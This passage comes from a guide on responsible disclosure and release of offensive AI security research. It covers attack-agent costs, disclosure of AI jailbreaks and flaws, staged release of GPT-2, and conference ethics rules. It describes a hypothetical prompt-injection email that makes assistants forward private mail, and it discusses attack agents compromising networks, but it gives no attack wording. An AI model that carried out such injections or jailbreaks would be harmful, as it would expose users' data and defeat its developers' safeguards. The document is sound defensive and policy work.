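|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 30% | $20 | $67 | 30 |
| New agent | 45% | $4 | $9 | 225 |
| New agent with a stronger model | 90% | $4 | $4.44 | 450 |

A paper that reported only the success rate would show a 50% improvement. The cost per success has fallen by a factor of 7.5, which matters more to a criminal who will accept any victim and can move on after a failure. For someone who wants to break into one particular machine, the success rate may matter more than a few dollars.

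The last row assumes that the stronger model costs the same to run. If it cost $12 a try instead, each success would cost about $13, more than with the weaker model. Authors therefore need to update both the success rate and the cost per try.

The calculation also leaves out labour. If each attempt with either tool took $100 of an operator's time, the cost per success would be $400 for existing tools and about $231 for the new agent, a much smaller difference. An agent that works without supervision would remove most of that labour, so authors should measure how much human help their agent needs.

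### Why the assessment ages

Attackers can replace the model inside a released agent without its authors' help. In the first Cochise paper, the agent ran on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and captured an average of 1.8 accounts in two hours, at $17.47 per account. In the 2026 paper, it captured about 16 accounts an hour with Gemini 3 Flash, at $0.11 each, and about 38 an hour with Claude Opus 4.7, at $0.74 each.

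Based on these hourly figures, the improvement is roughly 17 times for Gemini and 41 times for Claude. Happe and colleagues reported 16 to 25 times, so the size of the gain depends on the measure and the model. Better models may not explain all of the gain, because Happe and Cito also changed the code between the two papers. An agent that takes over a central server can also copy many users' credentials at once, which may inflate the count. Even so, both newer models took over at least one of the network's three domains, or administrative divisions, in every run.

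This makes "current models are too weak" a poor justification for releasing an agent. Happe and colleagues report that authors often use this justification, and argue that recent progress has weakened it. The RAND results support that argument, but the tests compared people using chatbots with an agent working largely alone, so they do not isolate the effect of a better model.

Happe and colleagues also consider whether authors are to blame for what later models make possible. They imagine a developer who builds in the best available safeguards, and someone who then installs a stronger model that gets around them. They see less reason to blame the developer if nobody could have foreseen this. Authors who release an agent now can hardly claim that nobody could foresee models improving, even if they cannot predict how much or when.

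A better model can also reduce a paper's marginal risk, because it improves the alternatives too. Suppose the stronger model in the worked example, running in an ordinary coding agent, succeeds on 80% of machines at $4 a try. Each success then costs $5, and the new agent saves an attacker only 56 cents. Attacks have become much cheaper, but the paper contributes less to them than before. It would contribute more if its harness let the stronger model carry out attacks that the model could not manage in an ordinary coding agent.

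In the checklist from their audit, Happe and Cito ask authors to explain how future models could change their analysis. Only 2 of the 54 audited papers said that better models would make their agents easier to abuse. To answer usefully, authors would report results for an older and a newer model, each with and without the new harness. They would also state what would change their conclusion, such as a cost per success below a stated amount or a first success against a defended network, and who will repeat the tests when a stronger model appears.

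## Choosing mitigations and telling those who can act on them

Once authors have worked out who might misuse their work, they can look for ways to stop those people or limit the damage. Researchers who build attack agents usually already have some protections, which they needed to run their experiments safely, but these do little against misuse.

### Why a safe experiment is not a safe release

Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo on emulated networks, which kept it away from real companies during the study but do not restrict anyone who downloads it.

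Human approval has a similar limit. Some agents pause before a risky action until a person approves it. Happe and colleagues call this "a safety measure, not a security one". The pause lets a well-meaning operator catch a mistake, but it doesn't stop a criminal, who will approve the attack. They also want designers to stop agents from copying out data without a person's authorization, but anyone with the source code can find and delete such a restriction. Keeping the code closed gives only limited protection, because language models can help turn a compiled program back into readable code.

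| Measure | Effect during the study | Effect once a stranger has the code |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test network | Keeps attacks away from real machines | None, because the stranger picks the network |
| Human approval of actions | Catches the agent's mistakes | Helps honest users avoid accidents, but does not stop a criminal |
| List of permitted targets in the code | Keeps the agent on its test machines | None, if the stranger edits the list |
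| Warning to a vendor | None | Can lead to a fix that protects the vendor's users |
| Detection method | Little | Helps defenders who install it notice an attack |
| Limits on access | Little | Reduce the number of strangers who get the code |

The first three measures in the table are experiment safeguards and the last three are misuse mitigations. Authors who list only experiment safeguards in their ethics statement have explained why the study was safe to run, but not why the work is safe to publish. Authors can limit access themselves as part of the release decision. The other two misuse mitigations depend on other people, so authors have to find those people and give them something they can use.

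### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The invented paper about email assistants illustrates the procedure. In it, an email with hidden instructions made four of five AI assistants forward their owners' messages to a stranger.

The authors first need to tell whoever can fix the problem, in this case the companies that make the four assistants. If a flaw is widespread, or many organisations have to cooperate on the fix, USENIX suggests using a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, instead of or as well as contacting each company. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work for software since 1988. It takes in reports, coordinates fixes among the affected vendors and then helps publish advisories.

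USENIX expects authors to disclose a flaw as soon as they discover it, because attackers may find it independently and vendors need time to fix it. Authors who want to wait must argue clearly and convincingly that the delay is best for users or people in general. The conference may reject their paper if they have neither disclosed the flaw nor justified the delay in this way. Wanting to finish more experiments would not meet this standard, since the delay would mainly benefit the researchers. A better reason might be that warning one vendor immediately would expose the users of several other vendors before a coordinator could reach those vendors.

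The report to the vendor should let its engineers reproduce the problem. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the reporter's location, which can determine which law applies. Of these details, most forms had a specific field only for the model's name. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two systems, CERT's and Google's, collected this information. Authors should therefore include their planned publication date even if the form has no field for it.

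Authors should sometimes report a problem without attaching the evidence. If a model produces sexual images of children, for example, possessing or sending the images may be a crime, so researchers need to find the right authority before they save or submit anything.

USENIX wants authors to state in the paper whom they told and what came of it. An acknowledgement is a weak outcome. Liu and colleagues received six, for example, but these do not show whether any of the AI search services became harder to manipulate. Authors can give the date of each report, the vendor's response and the result of repeating the attack afterwards.

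### How long to wait

An embargo is the period during which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret. A coordinator for several large open-source projects wrote on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that their maximum embargo was 90 days.

Conference schedules usually allow that much time. For USENIX Security 2026, the first submission deadline was 26 August 2025, and final versions were due 142 days later, on 15 January 2026. USENIX published the papers after that, but authors could ask it to hold a paper until the conference opened on 12 August 2026, 351 days after the submission deadline. However, USENIX also lets authors post preprints during review, and posting one early can eliminate all of that time.

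AI has made it harder to keep software flaws secret until they are fixed. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. An open-source coordinator wrote that handling so many reports in private was causing accidental disclosures before fixes were ready.

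Some maintainers have begun to doubt that embargoes are worth the effort. In Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on the same list, Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports secret. Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the same thread that maintainers should refuse embargoes on such flaws and work on a fix in public as fast as possible. As evidence, Bachmeyer noted that several groups using AI had reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo.

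Publishing a fix is risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was before users have installed the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that a freely downloadable model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Bachmeyer's argument is most convincing when a public model can find the flaw from an ordinary request and updates reach users quickly. It is weaker for a flaw that took researchers months of original work to find. Authors could check which case applies by giving a public model the affected software, without hints, and counting how often it finds the flaw.

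### Where the procedure fails for AI

A general-purpose attack agent like Incalmo has no single vendor to warn. Singer and colleagues told the model companies. It would also be sensible to tell the makers of network monitoring products, because they can look for the agent's behaviour whichever model it uses. If that model is freely downloadable, its developer can change the next version but cannot recall existing copies.

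A model's weakness may have no complete fix, even when the model has an identifiable developer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws are often only partial, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It therefore recommended that disclosures emphasise ways to reduce harm more than patches.

Developers give similar reasons for turning reports away. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Google's policy excluded jailbreaks, which get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

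Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are compatible, because blocking known jailbreaks does not prevent new ones. Google's first reason is less persuasive, because a jailbreak that helps someone plan an attack endangers people outside the session.

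A partial fix can still help a lot, depending on how often an attacker can try again. Suppose one company adds a filter that reduces the success rate of the invented email attack from 30% to 4% a try. If each try has an independent chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 tries against the same person, at a total cost of $40, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Without the filter, the probability would be above 99.9%. The filter would prevent most one-off attacks, but it would not reliably protect someone an attacker targets repeatedly.

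The authors and the company need to agree on an end date for an embargo on a flaw like this, or on a measurable improvement that would make publication acceptable, rather than simply waiting for a fix. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, advocates a shared benchmark of how well AI systems resist misuse, which would also let researchers compare defences.

One weakness may affect many models. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers then have to report it to each developer separately, often giving much the same information on different forms. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the weakness. A researcher who reports it to only one developer may therefore protect only that developer's users.

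### How developers take reports now

Of the vendors Piao and colleagues studied, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among large model developers, only 8% had no channel.

Whether a vendor accepts a report depends heavily on the kind of flaw. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, accepted reports of that, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks did so. The invented email attack is a prompt injection, but it also exposes a customer's private mail, so the researchers might do better to describe it as a data exposure.

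Piao and colleagues' data ended in August 2025. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the routes for reporting jailbreaks at five leading developers.

| Developer | Route for an outside researcher, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A paid programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
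| Anthropic | A similar paid programme, plus an unpaid channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that is open to anyone and requires no such agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product |
| SpaceXAI | An email address |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme |

Researchers who have an address to write to may still not get an answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a report of a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

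The non-disclosure agreements are a particular problem for researchers who want to publish. Anthropic's paid programme forbids participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside it without consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers should therefore read the terms before they submit anything, because submitting a report could prevent them from publishing their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this argument, since both have reported jailbreaks to developers, but they quote the restrictions directly from the programmes' rules.

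Anthropic's open channel followed a public dispute. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials heard in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public entirely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. If they are right, other developers may not open similar channels until something goes wrong.

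### What people have proposed instead

In an early proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) suggested that people who discover a dangerous AI capability report it even if no product has a flaw for a vendor to fix. A coordinator in the US government would pass serious reports to "defenders" (government agencies, AI companies and others able to respond) before the public learned of them. In one of their examples, someone makes an open-source biological design tool better at designing pathogens, and the government uses the warning to develop countermeasures.

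This plan suits a system like Incalmo better than ordinary disclosure does, because Incalmo's authors could have warned both network defenders and the companies that supply models. But Congress would have to appoint a coordinator, and agencies would have to act on the reports. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then report far too much, while others might keep quiet because they were unsure whether the law would protect them.

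Longpre and colleagues addressed a narrower problem, the repeated paperwork. Their tool, also called FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces one report in a standard machine-readable format, suggests recipients and, if the reporter agrees, sends the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. By default it keeps no copy, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The tool makes it much easier to warn everyone affected, but it cannot make them respond. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

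Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse with more authority. It would judge how serious each jailbreak is, notify every affected developer and relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo and then help the researcher publish. It would also publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix problems. In the meantime, they ask developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements so that researchers can warn governments and other companies, and can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait.

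Developers mostly grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria that outsiders cannot see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has proposed a common scale modelled on the one for software flaws. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Authors could use the same three measures in a misuse threat model. A common scale would make reports easier to compare, but it would not by itself provide the independent judge that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

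### Advice that defenders can use

When no vendor can remove a weakness, advice to defenders may be the most useful mitigation authors can offer. Generic advice, such as to install updates, use strong passwords and train staff, was available before the paper, so it does not offset any harm the paper adds.

Specific advice follows from how the attack works. In the email example, the researchers can recommend the confirmation step that protected the fifth assistant, and suggest that administrators look for messages an assistant has forwarded to addresses its owner had never used. Researchers who build a network attack agent could record the traffic from their test runs and publish patterns that monitoring software can search for. They should also say which kinds of defender can use these patterns, since a small firm may have no monitoring software.

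Authors can test a recommended defence by repeating the attack with it in place, and they should also try variations on the attack. They should report false alarms as well as successes, because administrators will probably turn off a detector that interrupts legitimate work every few minutes.

Detailed advice also reaches attackers, so authors should prefer defences that still work when attackers know about them. For example, asking the owner before forwarding anything still works, as long as owners read the question. Attackers can evade a filter that looks for a particular phrase once they know the phrase, so its developers may want to share the phrase privately.

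### Stating the harm that remains

USENIX expects authors to describe both the harms they have mitigated and those they have not. For experiments on live systems, it also asks why they could not reduce the remaining risks. A useful statement of remaining risk covers who can still cause harm, who would suffer it, how likely it is and why the authors accept the risk. "Some risk of misuse remains" gives a reviewer nothing to assess, because it would be true of almost any security paper.

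For the email attack, with invented results, it might read:

> One of the four affected assistants now asks for confirmation before forwarding mail, and the attack failed against it in all 100 new tries. Filters on two others reduced the attack's success to 4 in 100 tries. The maker of the fourth has not replied in 120 days, and the attack still succeeds there in 30 of 100 tries. Anyone who can email a user of that assistant can steal the user's messages when the user asks for an inbox summary. Users can prevent this by turning off automatic forwarding. We are publishing so that they know to protect themselves, but we have left out the wording of the attack.

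Readers can check each of these claims, disagree with the decision, and see the limits of the tests. An attack that fails in all 100 tries may still work occasionally, because a true success rate of up to about 3% would produce that result at least one time in 20.

Authors writing an equivalent statement for a network attack agent would have to mention attackers who run downloadable models, and say whether their own advice is realistic for organisations that are slow to install updates.

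Authors should draft this statement before they start the experiments, while they can still change or abandon the study. USENIX calls it unethical to foresee that an activity might cause harm, do it anyway and then document how other researchers could avoid the harm.

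## Deciding what to release

Authors can often reduce the remaining harm by changing what they release. In the email example, they left out the wording of the attack. They can decide separately whether to release each artifact.

### The parts of a release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides an AI system into the model itself, materials that help outsiders study its risks, and materials that help them rebuild it. These categories overlap. Training data can help someone copy a model, but an auditor may need the same data to find out why the model is biased.

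Security papers also have other parts, such as the prompts that made an attack work. The table applies this approach to the invented email attack, supposing the researchers also trained a small model to write the malicious emails.

| Part | What a misuser gains | What others lose without it | A possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Knowledge that the attack is possible | The warning | Publish |
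| Method detail | A shorter search for a working attack | An explanation of why the attack works | Publish in outline; give vendors the rest |
| Prompts | An attack to copy | A direct test of any fix | Give to vendors only |
| Code | Automation | A way to repeat the measurements | Publish a version that works only on simulated inboxes |
| Weights | New attacks without the cost of training | Fresh attacks for testing defences | Give to vetted researchers |
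| Training data | Examples to copy or to train another model on | A check for errors and gaps | Give to vetted researchers |
| Results | A guide to the weakest targets | Evidence for the paper's claims | Publish success rates, but remove attack text from the logs |

The material a team releases can reveal what it withholds. Test logs may contain withheld prompts, and a detailed appendix may let a coding agent recreate withheld code. Someone outside the team could search the whole package for such material before release. The paper's idea is the hardest part to withhold because the title and abstract usually reveal it.

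### Six ways to release

| Option | What it prevents | Cost to reproducibility and fairness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing directly, though every defender gets the same material | Little | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Delayed | Misuse before a fix reaches users | Nobody outside can check the work during the delay | No fix arrives, or attackers find the flaw first |
| Staged | Early misuse of the most capable version | Outsiders wait while chosen partners work | The full version leaks, or nobody notices misuse of the earlier ones |
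| Gated | Casual misuse by people who would not pass vetting | People without a well-known employer may not get in | Approved users pass on copies |
| Partial | Quick copying of a working attack | Others can repeat only some of the work | Someone fills in the missing part |
| None | Misuse by people who would have learned from the paper | Nobody outside can check or extend the work | Someone else finds the method and defenders are unprepared |

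Authors can combine these options. They might publish a paper immediately, give the code to vetted researchers, and release the code to everyone after a fix. About half of the offensive-agent papers that Happe and Cito audited were published with code or prompts. Crootof points out that researchers can always release something later but cannot take back a release. That is a reason to start with the more restrictive option when the risk is unclear, provided that somebody revisits the decision.

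A delay should end when a specific event occurs, such as a fix reaching most users. Staging is useful only if someone learns something between stages. There is no standard interval, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Staging also requires good security. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

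How well gating works depends on what users receive. If authors run a model on their own servers, they can record how people use it, limit the number of requests and cut off anyone who misuses it. If they let approved users download the weights, they cannot tell whether those users share the weights, and users can more easily remove safeguards such as content filters. Solaiman still considers gated downloads a useful obstacle. Even when a model stays on a server, outsiders can sometimes work out information its developer has withheld. For example, they used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of its GPT-3 models.

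A university group may not have the money to run a server for years, or the staff to vet strangers. Gating also lets authors refuse access to critics who want to challenge their results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that outside auditors in a staged release might similarly fear losing early access if they shared unflattering outputs, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access.

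### GPT-2, a historical case

OpenAI explained its decisions at each stage of GPT-2's 2019 release, so the case is still a useful record of how staging worked, even though the model is obsolete. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that anyone who could rent a suitable server could by then train the smallest version from scratch for that price.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many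 organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Examples of output from all four sizes; larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a model-sharing agreement that others could reuse |
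| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The date of the last stage comes from *OpenAI Language Model Update* (Nagel, 2019). OpenAI did not announce this schedule in advance. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI changed its position to a "staged release" in May.

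**What OpenAI learned between stages.** By August, OpenAI had four research organisations studying the full model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at an average of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

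OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If it also flagged 5% of human writing by mistake, and GPT-2 had written 1% of a million posts, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about 84% of its flags would be wrong. If it were right about 99.9% of both kinds of post, about 9% of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a deployed detector would probably need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It released its detector to help researchers, while accepting that attackers could use it to practise evasion.

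By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, built a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but decided against it to support responsible norms. Leahy's *Addendum* acknowledged that the copy performed significantly worse than the original.

Later that month, the two master's students at Brown University released their version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that the computing cost about $50,000, and reported performance similar to the original's on most of the datasets they tested. The students had no previous experience with language models, but they adapted Grover's published code, and Google provided the computing power. Other groups' openness had therefore removed much of the obstacle that OpenAI meant its secrecy to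 create. By November, larger language models were public too, but OpenAI kept to its staged release, partly to give others a complete example of one.

**Criticism.** Crootof reported that some commentators accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that outsiders could not study those risks without the model. The EFF wanted academics to have the full version. OpenAI's partnerships partly met this demand, but OpenAI chose the partners.

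Others defended the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that the field could progress sustainably only by considering misuse before release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

The public waited about six months for a full-size model, and OpenAI and its partners used the time to study persuasion, misuse and detection. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay prevented misuse, that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, or that nobody detected the misuse. There is no good way to tell which explanation is right without a comparable model that was released in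 full at the start.

The effect on other developers is easier to see. Hugging Face, the Grover team and the start-up AI21 Labs all limited releases of their own in 2019. Solaiman's review of releases up to 2022 found that restrictions on language models became more common after GPT-2, especially at large companies. Caution probably explains only part of this, because those companies also had products to protect. Jack Clark, who helped write the original GPT-2 announcement, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. But Willison (2024) reported that Clark still supported the announcement's call for governments to monitor AI's spread and capabilities.

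### Cases from biology and chemistry

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that a model for designing medicines had generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be toxic. The paper left out the list of molecules and suggested that developers offer such models through a controlled interface.

This partial release kept most of the benefit, since policymakers did not need the list to understand the warning, but it left independent chemists unable to check the predictions. Nobody made the molecules as part of the study, so the number measures how quickly a model can suggest candidates, not how many would work or how much easier an attack would become.

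Wittmann and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used gated access for their study of weaknesses in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They divided their data and code into tiers by hazard, and a separate biosecurity nonprofit, IBBIS, handles access requests. As with the neutral board proposed for staged releases, the researchers do not decide alone who may check their work. The arrangement still depends on approved users keeping the material secure, and on the nonprofit having the staff and money to continue.

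Developers can also alter the artifact before releasing it. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model with openly available weights, excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This should make the model less capable with those viruses for all users, including people developing vaccines. Someone with the omitted data and enough skill could weaken the protection by training the model further.

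In 2003 a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that a paper should be modified or rejected if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. *Nature*'s journals also have life-science authors declare dual-use hazards on a reporting form. The US policy of July 2026 applies to funding, not publication, so for most computational work the authors, their institution and the journal decide what to release.

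*Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a three-phase institutional review to AI research in biology. The institution identifies possible misuse, weighs the risks against the benefits, and then makes a decision that it revisits as the work develops. Hattab acknowledges that experts still disagree about how much AI models in biology lower the barriers to misuse.

### When a conference wants everything public

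Open-science rules let reviewers check an attack agent's results by running it, but an author who always follows these rules may have to publish a working attack.

USENIX's artifact rules for its 2026 conference required authors to share their artifacts when they submitted a paper, or to explain why they could not. One accepted reason was to keep attackers from using a method before defences are deployed. If the reviewers did not agree with the reason, the authors had to share the material or have the paper rejected.

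The exception also covered only the sensitive parts. USENIX recommended placing these in an archive that supports restricted access, such as Zenodo, and still required authors to publish everything else. It could withdraw its acceptance of a paper if the authors restricted harmless material as well. For the email attack, a sufficient explanation might read:

> We have publicly archived the test code, the simulated inboxes and all success rates. We are withholding the 40 emails that worked, because one assistant is still vulnerable. Reviewers can read them through an anonymous link. We will publish them once that assistant's maker has deployed a fix, and will review this decision in six months if it has not.

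USENIX made acceptance conditional on the shared artifacts staying public, and did not count GitHub, where authors can delete their code, as a permanent archive. Permanent archives help later researchers repeat a study, but they also prevent authors from withdrawing an attack agent when a better model makes it much more effective, as happened with Cochise. Authors who foresee this should ask for restricted access before publication, because they may not be able to change the terms afterwards.

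The rules for 2027 are somewhat broader. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for not sharing an artifact publicly. Authors should still submit the artifact for review if they can, and state that it will stay private. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see it. This lets reviewers check a result without making the artifact public, but it doesn't help researchers who want to repeat the work years later.

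The 2026 wording suited a flaw that someone would eventually fix. "Adversarial risk" does not assume a fix, so it could also cover a general-purpose attack agent like Incalmo, for which no complete defence is likely. The call does not define the term, and authors who simply prefer to keep their code private could also try to invoke it. Reviewers can guard against this by asking which attackers the code would help and what those attackers could do without it. Machine-learning conferences have addressed the same tension, for instance with a NeurIPS question about safeguards for releasing high-risk models and data.

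### Testing whether withholding works

Withholding information protects people only if it makes misuse harder, which authors can test before publishing. For *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) had experienced engineers try to rebuild the method from the public text, and concluded that rebuilding it would still take substantial work.

To run such a test, authors would give skilled people who had not worked on the project exactly what the public will see, along with the tools an attacker would have. The authors would record how long each person worked, how much money each spent and whether the result succeeded against a safe test target. They could also give a second group the full release and compare the two groups to estimate how much protection the omission provides.

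Small tests can be misleading. If three engineers all fail, the true success rate for people like them could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate three failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. The engineers may also give up sooner than a criminal who expects to make money. Authors should therefore report how many people tried and how many hours they spent, as well as whether they succeeded.

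They should test AI agents too. Lee's experiment with Firefox, in which a freely downloadable model turned security fixes into working attacks, suggests that a model can sometimes reconstruct what a publisher left out. Suppose the three engineers can't rebuild the missing program, but a coding agent does so in 2 of 10 tries at $150 a try. If an attacker can recognise a success, withholding the program adds only $750 to the attacker's costs on average. That might discourage a casual attacker, but not a criminal group. The authors would then have to withhold more of the method, or accept that withholding the program offers little protection and publish it for its benefits.

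These tests also show when an omission is unnecessary. If people with the full code do no better than people using existing tools, withholding it inconveniences other researchers without protecting anyone. Authors would have to repeat the tests when much better models appear, since a description that was too vague for one model may be enough for a better one.

Other evidence becomes available only after publication. Authors who restrict access to an artifact can put a distinctive mark in each recipient's copy to trace leaks. They can search public repositories for copies and independent replications. They can also record how many researchers they turned away and how long the others waited, which would show some of the burden on research that a count of attacks would miss. None of these methods would detect a careful attacker who kept a copy private, so finding no leaks is only weak evidence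 that the restrictions are working.

### Who decides when no conference is involved

Many AI companies and research organisations publish on their own websites without outside review. Crootof asks whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should weigh the risks, and suggests that the right choice may depend on the kind of harm. In practice, the organisation that did the work usually decides what to release.

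Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, starts every new project at the most restricted level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The organisation calls this "differential publishing" because it gives different audiences different amounts of information. It shares sensitive information with as few people as practical, removes it from publications, and runs an experiment only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms.

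Keeping research private by default reverses the usual academic practice of sharing work unless someone objects. It makes accidental publication less likely and forces the team to think about release before finishing the paper. But useful work may stay private because nobody has time to argue for releasing it. Apollo Research does not explain in its norms who makes the decision, what evidence is enough or whether anyone can appeal. It does exclude staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. A similar rule for release decisions would help, since an evaluator's clients may prefer some results to stay private.

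OpenAI's account of its May 2019 decision gives a more detailed picture of a laboratory's internal review. Before releasing the 355-million version of GPT-2, the company considered:

- how easily different users could produce coherent text with each size, and how much human help they needed
- how soon others were likely to replicate and publish the model
- evidence of actual use, and what experts inferred about use that nobody could observe
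- demonstrations of possible misuse
- demand for beneficial uses
- the views of outside experts and people the release might affect

OpenAI admitted that it was uncertain about some of these factors. In August it also said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model. Outsiders could therefore challenge its reasoning, though they had no power over the decision. Crootof recommends such transparency as a check on organisations that use safety as an excuse for secrecy. Without releasing a system, an organisation can still describe what it does and explain why it is being withheld.

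Researchers within a team may also disagree. Solaiman cites a survey of language-technology researchers in which only about half thought developers should bear ethical responsibility for later misuse of a system they had released. A small university group could ask a colleague with no stake in the paper to review the release plan, and agree beforehand not to publish until the team has answered the reviewer's objections. The group should also name someone to handle access requests and repeat the tests after the student who wrote the code leaves.

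## What security conferences require and how they review it

When a team submits a paper to a conference, outside reviewers can question its decisions and reject the paper. The four most influential computer security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) traces how these four came to regulate ethics and reports what the researchers it surveyed think of the result.

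### From one sentence to a compulsory section

In the 2000s the conferences were small enough that the whole programme committee (the researchers who review submissions) could discuss every paper in one room. Arguments were mostly about research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and the use of leaked personal data. People who took part told Hantke and colleagues that reviewers at the time considered ethics without written rules.

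USENIX Security was the first of the four main security conferences to include an ethics requirement in its call for papers, adding one sentence in 2013. Authors who experimented on people, or analysed non-public data about them, had to disclose whether an ethics board had reviewed the study and explain how they had protected participants. The requirement did not cover attack programs that researchers tested only on their own machines, or the misuse of published results by others. NDSS added ethics to its call in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS did so in 2017. IEEE S&P was the first of the four to mention *The Menlo Report*, in 2022, ten years after the report was published.

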